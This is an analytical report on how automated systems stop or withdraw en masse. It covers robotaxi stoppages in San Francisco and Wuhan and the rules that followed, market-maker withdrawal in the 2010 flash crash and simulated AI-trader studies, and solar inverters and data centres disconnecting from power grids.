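Smith, the legal scholar who wants a minimum standard for where cars may stop, offered three explanations soon after the event and labelled them as speculation. The power cut may have knocked out the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to reach anyone. Or the helpers may have got through, but the cars rejected every suggestion as unsafe. Or poor handling of the queue of requests may have added to the delays. Smith has seen companies across the industry with poor systems for assessing, ranking and reassigning requests when there are more than the staff can answer, and warns of "spiraling delays" beyond those that a staff shortage alone would cause.

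Such a spiral could develop in the invented fleet. Suppose a car requests permission to cross, waits two minutes, and gets its answer after the traffic has changed, so it has to send another request. If this happens with one answer in five, the helpers still give 140 answers a minute, but only 112 release a car. The number of stopped cars rises from 300 to 440. The wait then lengthens from about two minutes to about four, so even more answers come too late. A company could break this loop by discarding old requests or first answering the cars whose view is least likely to have changed.

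Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the third of Smith's explanations better than the others, though a backlog alone doesn't show that the company managed its queue badly, since it could have had too few remote helpers.

### The case for the cars

Waymo blames most of San Francisco's gridlock that night on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, rather than on its own cars. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Robotaxis that stopped in this traffic may often have been stuck behind human drivers, and the published counts don't separate those stops from stops to wait for a remote helper.

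Most of the cars also seem to have coped. Waymo told Fortune that most active trips ended normally before the cars parked or returned to their depots. CBS News likewise reports that most cars pulled over and parked, and that 63 stopped in junctions to wait for human commands. The city counted the same number of retrievals, so the figure probably describes the cars that never recovered. Most of the nearly 1,600 long stops must have ended without a tow truck.

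According to CBS News, 5G mobile service failed when the power went out, and the cars lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed people rather than the cars. He argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required them to have one. On this view, the city and state did not trust the cars to act alone, so they made them depend on a link that was likely to fail in an emergency.

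The backlog of requests looks like a larger problem than patchy mobile coverage, though patchy coverage may have slowed some answers. Waymo blamed a surge of requests, which could only pile up if they arrived. It did not blame the mobile network, even though a failed network would have been a convenient excuse. If Riggs is right that the network was the cause, extra helpers would have made no difference, because no car could have reached them. Riggs has a stronger point about the remedy, since Waymo's changes after the outage give the cars more freedom to decide for themselves, which is roughly what Riggs recommends.

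### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, runs hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive calls about cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars had stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with fast traffic on both sides and passengers afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the cars.

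Road conditions were ordinary, with no blackout or storm, and human drivers had no trouble except with the robotaxis. Wuhan police attributed the event to a "system malfunction" but did not say what had malfunctioned. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

Unofficial evidence suggests that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, quotes a passenger whose car played an automated message about a "network issue" some 30 minutes after it stopped. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the outlet that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together.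 *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026), a column published on a Chinese news site a hundred days after the event, says that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. The column names no source for this, and another passenger saw a screen message that gave the driving system as the cause.

If the column is right, one fault in a shared system triggered the same fallback in every car, which makes Wuhan an almost pure common-cause stop. Nothing suggests that many of the cars stopped because others did. The event would count as a withdrawal triggered by a system fault, with no distribution shift on the road. Better training can't remove this kind of uniformity, because cars with quite different driving software would still have stopped together if they all depended on the same servers.

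The cars' fallback of stopping in traffic made things worse. The passenger who heard the message about the network was on the elevated ring road, and the car moved off the main carriageway only after the emergency button finally got a response. That car, at least, was physically able to leave the traffic lane. Zhu argued that cars in this position should pull over instead of stopping in traffic.

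Help was as hard to get as in San Francisco. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). With 100 cars stopped and some carrying passengers, a support line that normally handles a few problems an hour would face dozens of calls within minutes. Staff get no relief when the cars can't send requests for help, because the passengers call instead.

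### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on the evening of 4 July 2026, this time without a power outage, after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Crowds were leaving the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, along a few roads, and the authorities had closed some of them without warning. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes videos of Waymos in long lines, blocking the road at random and stuck in a roundabout. One driver spent two hours in the jam.

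Nobody has established how many cars were involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number at around a dozen. Waymo cited the unplanned closures in statements to reporters, but SlashGear found no account of the event on the company's own channels.

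Some of the cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and crews had to tow them away. A car with a flat battery can't move even when the road ahead clears, so it holds up everything behind it until a tow truck gets through the same jam. The stops were therefore self-reinforcing for a reason unrelated to uncertainty or remote helpers.

The event involved both unfamiliar conditions and ordinary congestion. Sudden closures on a crowded night are unusual enough to confuse a driving system, and bystanders blamed the cars for errors that backed up traffic for blocks. But human drivers were stuck in the same place, and a car with no free road ahead has to wait however well its software handles the scene. Reporters described no system-wide fault like the one in Wuhan.

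Some cars were also not cautious enough that night. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that at least two Waymos drove through lit fireworks and that one of them, which was empty, caught fire. An operator that responded to the traffic jam by making every car stop less readily could make such accidents more likely.

### What Waymo changed

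After the December outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, told supervisors in March that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance when they meet a dark signal. In the hypothetical fleet, this would reduce the load on remote helpers more than any realistic increase in staff, because it would prevent requests rather than speed up the answers.

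It has two limits. First, somebody at Waymo has to recognise a regional outage and send the message to the cars, which requires the connection that CBS News reported as lost. Second, the message covers only one kind of event, so it could not help cars in the Presidio, where the traffic lights had power but the roads were closed. The next mass stoppage may well have a different trigger that nobody has written a message for.

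Waymo also described a triage system that ranks operational problems by urgency, and more training for the staff who answer its emergency line. Helpers can use triage to choose which cars wait, although it doesn't let them answer more requests. If 300 cars have to stand still, it matters whether they are at the kerb or in front of a fire station. Helpers can also free several cars at once by starting with the one at the head of a blocked line, as in the warehouse corridor.

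Waymo gave supervisors few details to help them judge these measures. It said it had improved its staffing for large incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Jain maintained that Waymo can add helpers as demand rises, and that having some of them in the Philippines had not mattered in December. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for daily operation but not for disasters.

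Outside experts asked for more than the company offered. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters, in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail, that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size matters because a ratio of helpers to cars that works when a few cars have trouble at a time fails when hundreds have trouble together.

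### New rules in California

AB 1777, which California's legislature passed in 2024, before the blackout, gave robotaxi operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted those 30 seconds with the wait of more than 50 minutes in December. The law also lets police issue notices to manufacturers when their driverless cars break traffic rules, and it provides for emergency geofences, which are electronic boundaries around areas the cars must avoid (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*).

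California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since adopted new regulations, some effective immediately and others being phased in. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists the main ones. Manufacturers must give emergency crews a two-way link with a 30-second response time, and must direct their fleets out of a geofenced area within two minutes of an order. Remote staff must meet training and qualification standards, and the department can restrict a company's operations when safety requires it.

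These rules mostly concern how quickly emergency crews can reach the company. A quick answer on the phone doesn't guarantee that a remote operator can move the car. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't, and that firefighters then have to do it themselves. A stalled car waiting for help also can't comply with an order to leave within two minutes. None of the provisions that Land Line lists limits how long a car may stand in a traffic lane while its request for help is in the queue.

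SB 1246, a newer law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, deals more directly with many cars stopping together. Most of it applies from 1 July 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that companies will have to notify local governments of system-wide failures and provide local technicians who can attend incidents in person. The law also regulates where remote drivers may work and what licences they need. Local authorities will be able to fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

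A fine of that size is small for a company such as Waymo, and 30 minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait. The 40-minute delay in December would have exceeded the limit, but a 25-minute delay would not. Local technicians may matter more, because they can clear a car when the connection has failed or the remote helpers have fallen behind. But a few dozen technicians could not quickly clear several hundred cars in a jammed city.

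Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had contacted the state about the cars' part in the 4 July traffic. Four days after the fireworks, the US road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. It told them to make fixing this a priority and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

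### China's permit freeze and new standard

Chinese regulators reacted more sharply. In April 2026 they stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report that The Standard relayed. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand to more cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether while local authorities investigated, but its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide kept their services running.

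Regulators finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June and by late July were gradually issuing permits again in some cities, The Straits Times reports. By 3 August passengers could again order an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts, about four months after the stoppage. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in its driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

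Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reported in August that draft revisions to China's road traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling traffic violations that happen while a car is driving itself. A mandatory safety standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027 deals more directly with what happened in Wuhan. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it sets requirements for when and how a vehicle must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under the version the drafters completed in June, a car whose connection is unstable, or whose remote assistance has failed, must control itself sensibly with its onboard systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

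## Automated traders that stop trading

Usually nobody notices when an automated trader stops. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, which blocks the road, it does harm only if others were counting on it to trade. The best-documented case, the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, involved ordinary automation that followed fixed rules. The evidence on AI traders comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### How a market loses its buyers

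People who want to sell a share rarely arrive at the same moment as people who want to buy it. A *market maker* trades with both by posting two prices, called *quotes*. It offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a slightly higher price, the ask. If it buys a share at $99.99 and sells it at $100.01, it keeps two cents, and it can do this thousands of times a day. The exchange lists all waiting orders in an *order book*. A market is *liquid* if traders can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much, which requires many waiting orders close to the current price.

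Market making is dangerous when prices fall fast, because the maker keeps buying shares that will be worth less by the time it can sell them. Many firms therefore program their software to cancel their quotes when the price moves beyond a set volatility limit. This protects the firm, but it leaves fewer buyers for the next seller.

Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 100 shares at every one-cent price step. The most cautious leaves once the price has fallen 5 cents, the next at 10 cents, and so on up to 50. Sellers then place a series of 5,000-share orders. The first order lowers the price by 5 cents, and one maker leaves. The second lowers it by 5.6 cents because only nine makers are left, and the third, with eight left, lowers it by 6.3. Only two makers remain for the seventh order, which lowers the price by 25 cents. By then the price has fallen 70 cents and all ten makers have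 left, so there would be no buyer for an eighth order.

If no maker had withdrawn, the same seven orders would have lowered the price by 35 cents, so withdrawal doubled the fall. The smaller fall would still have exceeded the limits of seven makers. The other three stops were knock-on stops caused by the extra fall, like those of overloaded robots in the load-sharing models.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

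The US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) published their account of the crash as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of individual trades. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

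Traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010), noted that sellers were already having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more.

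At first other traders absorbed the selling, including arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares, spreading the pressure to the stock market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fastest traders then began to sell too, and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which set the program's pace, although few of those contracts were reaching buyers who meant to keep them. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's number.

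At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points, or a little over half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction. Prices then steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

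A separate crisis in individual shares began as the futures were recovering. Many firms had their own automatic pauses, each based on a different combination of market signals, according to passages of the official report quoted by Benzinga. Firms were also less willing to offer prices because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would later cancel. WatersTechnology reports that internalizers, firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, stopped doing so. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for less than a cent and others for $100,000.

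### How much of the fall came from withdrawal

Selling alone would have caused a sharp fall in the futures market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net up to 2:45, while those buying to keep bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for others to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the market's regular intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, either that day or on the three days before. Even if they had all stayed and bought that many, the price would have had to fall far enough to attract other buyers for at least 24,000 contracts.

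It is less clear how far the intermediaries withdrew. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three previous days. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the other intermediaries, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. During the fall, the High Frequency Traders' holdings moved with prices much as they had on earlier days, while the Market Makers' pattern changed. The High Frequency Traders' share of trading shrank from 34 to 29 per cent and the Market Makers' from 10.5 to 9 per cent, but total volume more than doubled, so both groups traded more contracts than usual. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders worsened the fall by quickly selling about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

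The records contain completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they don't show why an order book is nearly empty. Buyers may have cancelled their orders, or sellers may have used up the orders faster than anyone replaced them.

The recovery is better evidence that missing buyers mattered. FOW reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. If it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, as WatersTechnology's account implies, it sold more than half of them after the price hit its low. The program was therefore selling during both the fall and the recovery, though other sellers had eased off by then. Individual shares provide even clearer evidence, because no ordinary sale is large enough to push a sound company's share price to one cent if anyone is making a serious offer to buy it.

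### Why one departure encourages the next

A market maker who stays after the others have left has to buy whatever sellers bring, so each departure gives the rest more reason to go. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, study this kind of incentive with a game. Many investors, some human and some AI, each decide whether to run or stay. Running can mean selling assets or withdrawing funds, so the game does not separate the two as the evidence from 2010 partly does. The number θ measures how resilient the system is, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. Running pays nothing. Staying costs *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis, so

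expected payoff from staying = b × P(no crisis) − c.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, an investor stays only when the chance of avoiding a crisis is above 40 per cent. Each investor who runs lowers that chance for the rest.

Nobody knows θ exactly, and each investor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate. The game then has a single solution, in which investors run when their estimates are low enough, and a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

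θ* = c/b.

This is because an investor whose estimate is exactly on the borderline can't tell whether few or many others have lower estimates, and so treats every share of runners from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c. This is zero when θ = c/b, which is 0.4 here. A system with θ at 0.35 could lose a third of its investors without harm, but it still has a crisis because too many of them expect others to leave.

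Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to have better information than human investors. Better information does not change θ*, but it makes investors act more alike. If their estimates of θ are off by up to 0.1 either way, with all errors in that range equally likely, 65 per cent of investors run at θ = 0.35. At 0.45, 15 per cent run needlessly and no crisis follows. If the maximum error shrinks to 0.01, everyone runs at 0.35 and nobody does at 0.45. Crises do not become more common, but the small, harmless runs that might have served as a warning disappear.

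Speed does change the threshold. Suppose a human who tries to run gets out in time with probability *p*, while AI always does, and a share μ of investors are AI. Then

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If *p* is 0.5, a crisis occurs only when θ is below 0.2 in an all-human market, 0.3 in a half-AI market, and 0.4 in an all-AI market. Slow exits by humans protect the system, because an investor who fails to get out does no damage.

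Both formulas are theorems within the game. The argument about common data comes partly from the economist Christian Hellwig, who showed in 2002 that if investors also see a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private ones, the same conditions can lead either to a general run or to none. Danielsson and Uthemann add the assumption that AI systems, which often share data and designs, rely more heavily on such common signals. Their warning that AI could compress a crisis from days into minutes is a conjecture, since the game has only one round and doesn't model how long a run takes. In the earlier *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they argued without a formal model that AI systems dealing with each other would face the same pre-emptive runs as humans.

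The game also leaves out how traders come back. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, works out mathematically when market makers leave a stylised cryptocurrency market and when they return. The makers earn a fixed spread for taking the other side of trend-followers' trades, and lose money when the trend continues. Each maker's trades protect the others by shortening trends. As more money follows trends, market making becomes less profitable, until all the makers leave together. A maker who came back alone would face the longer trends caused by the departures, so none return until much of the trend-following money has gone. In Aldridge's worked example, the makers leave when that money reaches 0.51 units and return only when it falls below 0.21. Nobody has tested this on real market makers.

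### Simulated makers that pull back

A simulation could measure the effect of withdrawal by running the same market with and without it. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, built a simulated market that would allow this comparison. They collected 66 crashes and steep falls from a Bitcoin futures market and had a language model suggest how four kinds of trader would behave in them. They then ran the simulated market 500 times with 100 rule-following agents. Each market maker cancels all its quotes when recent volatility exceeds its own limit, so makers leave one after another, as in the ten-maker example.

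The price crashed in 17.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 per cent when the traders' characteristics came from broad random ranges and 15.2 per cent when they came from earlier studies. The crash rate therefore depends heavily on how traders behave, but Pham and colleagues report no run with the withdrawal rule switched off. Extreme price moves were far rarer than in the real market, which Pham and colleagues attribute partly to market makers acting independently and so seldom leaving together. They cite Kirilenko and colleagues as having shown that withdrawal amplified the 2010 crash, but the trade records in that study cannot establish this.

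In Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrashGym*, the maker thins its orders instead of cancelling them. It spreads them over 40 price levels on each side and, after a shock, keeps this share of its usual quantity at each level:

share kept = max(0.25, 1 − βs/κ).

Here *s* measures stress, which is the distance the price has fallen plus the size of its latest move. β is how strongly the market maker reacts to stress, and κ sets the scale. With β = 0.5 and κ = 40, the market maker keeps 70 per cent of its orders at a stress of 24, and a quarter at 60 or above. It never leaves completely, so the order book can't empty the way it nearly did in 2010.

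Lu and colleagues used this market to test the judgement of a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model had to choose between making an indebted trader sell half its holding before the shock and posting a standing order to buy. It chose the better remedy in 30 of 48 cases without experimenting, and in 37 when it could first experiment on a copy of the market. The simulator has a setting that adds withdrawal separately, which could be used to measure how much thinning contributes, but Lu and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

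### Language-model traders that held and that sold

The clearest comparison is *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), although it is mainly about selling. Wang and Saxena gave three language models 300 shares and asked each what to do in 108 situations, three times per situation. Half the situations included an invented headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw it, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

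Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for an hour. The share is worth $100, and "value traders" buy below that price and sell above it. As volatility rises, each sale moves the price up to five times as far, imitating how liquidity thinned in 2010. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in more than nine out of ten runs, and with 300 it did so in every run.

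Agents that held did not move the market. In one test, heavy selling by an outside trader lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3 per cent, while adding 400 Luna agents left it at 9.2. Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including a false report from 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon. That report led 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents to crash the market in every run. Luna agents almost always held, usually answering that the report needed confirmation. A market of Luna agents did not move, even though hundreds of them declined to act on the same doubtful news at the same moment.

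This was harmless because everybody in that market relied on the value traders, not the Luna agents, to buy. Wang and Saxena varied the number of value traders and the thinning of liquidity in separate tests.

| Change to the simulated market | Outside crash, no AI agents | Outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline: runs that crash with 200 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 17.3% | 93% |
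| Half the value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% | 100% |
| Twice the value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Liquidity does not thin | 9.2% | 13.4% | 0% |

With half as many value traders and the same selling, the price fell twice as far, even with no AI agents present. The DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash by 8.1 percentage points when liquidity thinned and by 4.2 when it didn't, so thinning accounts for about half of the damage they added. After the fake headline, sales by 200 agents nearly always caused a crash if liquidity thinned and never did if it stayed constant. Sales by 400 agents were heavy enough to crash the market either way.

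Inaction therefore does harm only where others depend on the action. A market maker who stops trading removes a buyer that other traders were counting on, but an investor who holds does not. The same agent can move between these roles. Gemini's agents bought during some of the price falls, and traders who had come to rely on that buying would be harmed if the agents all began to hold.

The choice of fallback matters for the same reason. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that freezes an agent's orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall. With 400 agents, the rule removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and cut the average fall after the fake headline from about 9.6 to 1.1 per cent. It also produced false alarms, freezing a group of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times in an average calm hour. They also tested a stop-loss, a common safety rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount,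 here 3 per cent. Both rules protect a single investor, but a stop-loss needs a buyer while the price is falling. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses of more than half the price, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

The freeze worked so well partly because it applied only to the AI agents, while the value traders kept buying. If the value traders had frozen too, the market would have lost the buyers that stopped the fall. The result supports a freeze for investors but not for market makers.

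### Trading halts

An exchange can also halt all trading. This avoids the main danger of traders withdrawing at different times, which is that others keep selling when there are no buy orders. The halt gives buyers time to check the news and enter orders, and an auction then sets a price from all the orders.

The main evidence for trading pauses is the five-second pause during the 2010 crash. Slides from the SEC (2010) date the start of the rebound to that pause. But this is a single case, and nobody knows how the price would have moved otherwise. According to Benzinga's extracts, the existing market-wide halts did not trigger that day. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares.

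Under the current US rule for large shares, as Wang and Saxena model it, the price can't move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. This pause never triggered in 300 simulated runs with the fake headline, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price. In the outside crash, where the price fell slightly faster, trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 per cent to 12.9 per cent.

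A long-standing objection to trading halts is that an approaching halt speeds up selling, because traders want to get out before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. Danielsson and Uthemann's formula for speed seems to imply the opposite, since making attempts to leave more likely to fail lowers the crisis threshold, but the formula comes from a game in which everyone decides at once. The game therefore leaves out the reason each trader has to sell first if early sellers can get out and late ones can't.

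China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection. A new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in the main index and closed it for the day after 7 per cent. Falling prices triggered both limits on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. This doesn't prove that the halts caused the rush to sell, because investors had other reasons to sell and there was no similar market without the rule for comparison. The simulation by Wang and Saxena can't settle the question either, because the information their agents received did not include the limit.

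If the magnet effect is real, it should be weaker for a short pause, because a trader shut out for five seconds loses much less than one shut out until the next day. The good result in 2010 may therefore be typical of short pauses, and the bad one in 2016 typical of long halts.

### Duties to keep quoting

Regulators can instead require market makers to keep quoting prices. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that nobody in the E-mini market had such a duty in 2010, and its buy orders almost disappeared. But many of the shares that traded at absurd prices that afternoon had market makers who were required to quote. They could comply with "stub quotes", which were offers that nobody expected to lead to a trade, such as to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. When the serious orders were gone, some shares sold at stub-quote prices.

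In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended this practice by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the best current price, 8 per cent for the largest shares during most of the day. The rules prevent sales at one cent, but a market maker can still offer to buy only a small quantity and lower its price after every trade.

Market makers are limited more by how much they can hold than by their willingness to trade. The E-mini's regular intermediaries held at most 6,000 contracts when buyers were needed for 30,000, and a duty to post prices would not have given them the money to hold five times as much. A strict duty is also expensive for market makers, because they must keep buying when they expect to lose money. Some might leave the business, which would make the market less liquid on ordinary days too.

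The alternative to requiring market makers to stay is to pay them. In Aldridge's model, a larger payment for each trade they absorb lets them withstand more trend-chasing money before they leave. It also brings them back sooner after a collapse, which a duty they have already broken may not do.

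## Power equipment and computing services that disconnect themselves

Electricity grids have rules that require power plants to stay connected during short disturbances, which closely resemble a market maker's duty to keep quoting. Grids need these rules because power plants, like many large customers, have equipment that disconnects them when voltage or frequency passes a set limit. Large computing services similarly stop using servers that fail a test. Nearly all of this is ordinary automation with limits that engineers chose in advance. However, these are the best-documented cases of self-protective withdrawal, because investigators and companies have published what stopped, when, and under which rule.

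### How one disconnection affects the rest

Alternating current goes through 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency stays steady only while plants supply as much power as customers use. It falls when a plant disconnects, because the other plants' generators slow down, and rises when a large customer disconnects, because the generators speed up.

Voltage varies more from place to place. It tends to rise when a line suddenly carries less power. It also depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

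Owners set their equipment to disconnect when voltage or frequency leaves the normal range, because high voltage can destroy electronics, low voltage can shut down computers, and the wrong frequency can damage turbines. The effect on everyone else depends on what disconnects and when. If the frequency is low, a factory that disconnects eases the power shortage, while a power plant that disconnects makes it worse. If the voltage is high, it rises further when a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects.

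### Solar plants that misread the frequency

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire burned towards a group of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits. Protective switches cleared all of them normally, but after four of them solar plants stopped supplying power. The worst loss came at 11:45 a.m., when output fell by 1,178 megawatts (MW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The plants stopped in response to the short circuit, which had not itself cut any of them off. The fullest account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grids.

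About 700 MW of solar generation stopped because inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, misread the grid's frequency. Many registered 57 hertz or less, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867. A cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz and 17.5 at 57, so an inverter that times a single cycle will read 57 hertz if distortion delays the wave by just under a millisecond. Manufacturers had set these inverters to disconnect within 10 milliseconds of such a reading and stay off for about five minutes. They later recommended that inverters wait long enough before disconnecting for the distorted wave to pass.

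Many of the manufacturers also thought that NERC's standard at the time required a plant to disconnect immediately at 57 hertz, when it only allowed this.

Inverters producing about another 450 MW stopped supplying current because the voltage had dropped. They stayed connected and resumed when the voltage recovered, then took about two minutes to return to full output.

This was a common-cause stop, since the same short circuit affected each inverter separately. The lost power lowered the frequency slightly, but nothing in NERC's account suggests this made other plants disconnect. The local utility and grid operator counted eleven such losses between that day and May 2017.

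### Data centres that switch to their own power

Customers can also disconnect in large numbers. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. The grid then lost around 1,500 MW of demand. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, all of it came from data centres whose own controls had switched them to backup power.

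Short circuits on power lines often clear by themselves, so automatic switches reconnect a failed line a few times before leaving it disconnected. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another voltage dip. The voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

Most data centres can easily survive one such dip. Batteries take over at once, and in the most common designs the load returns to the grid automatically when the voltage recovers. But many of the centres were also set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay on it until a person reconnected them. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

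Each rule was reasonable on its own, but combining them caused the trouble. Reconnecting a line usually restores it, and a data centre has good reason not to rely on a supply that has failed three times in a minute. If the switches had waited just over a minute before each later round of attempts, no minute would have contained more than two dips, and the counting rule would not have triggered. The line would have been out of service for longer before the switches stopped trying to reconnect it, but that matters little when the fault is permanent.

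The disturbance was easy to manage. The frequency rose to only 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supplies reactive power. A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected after a line failed. This raised the voltage, which led a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect.

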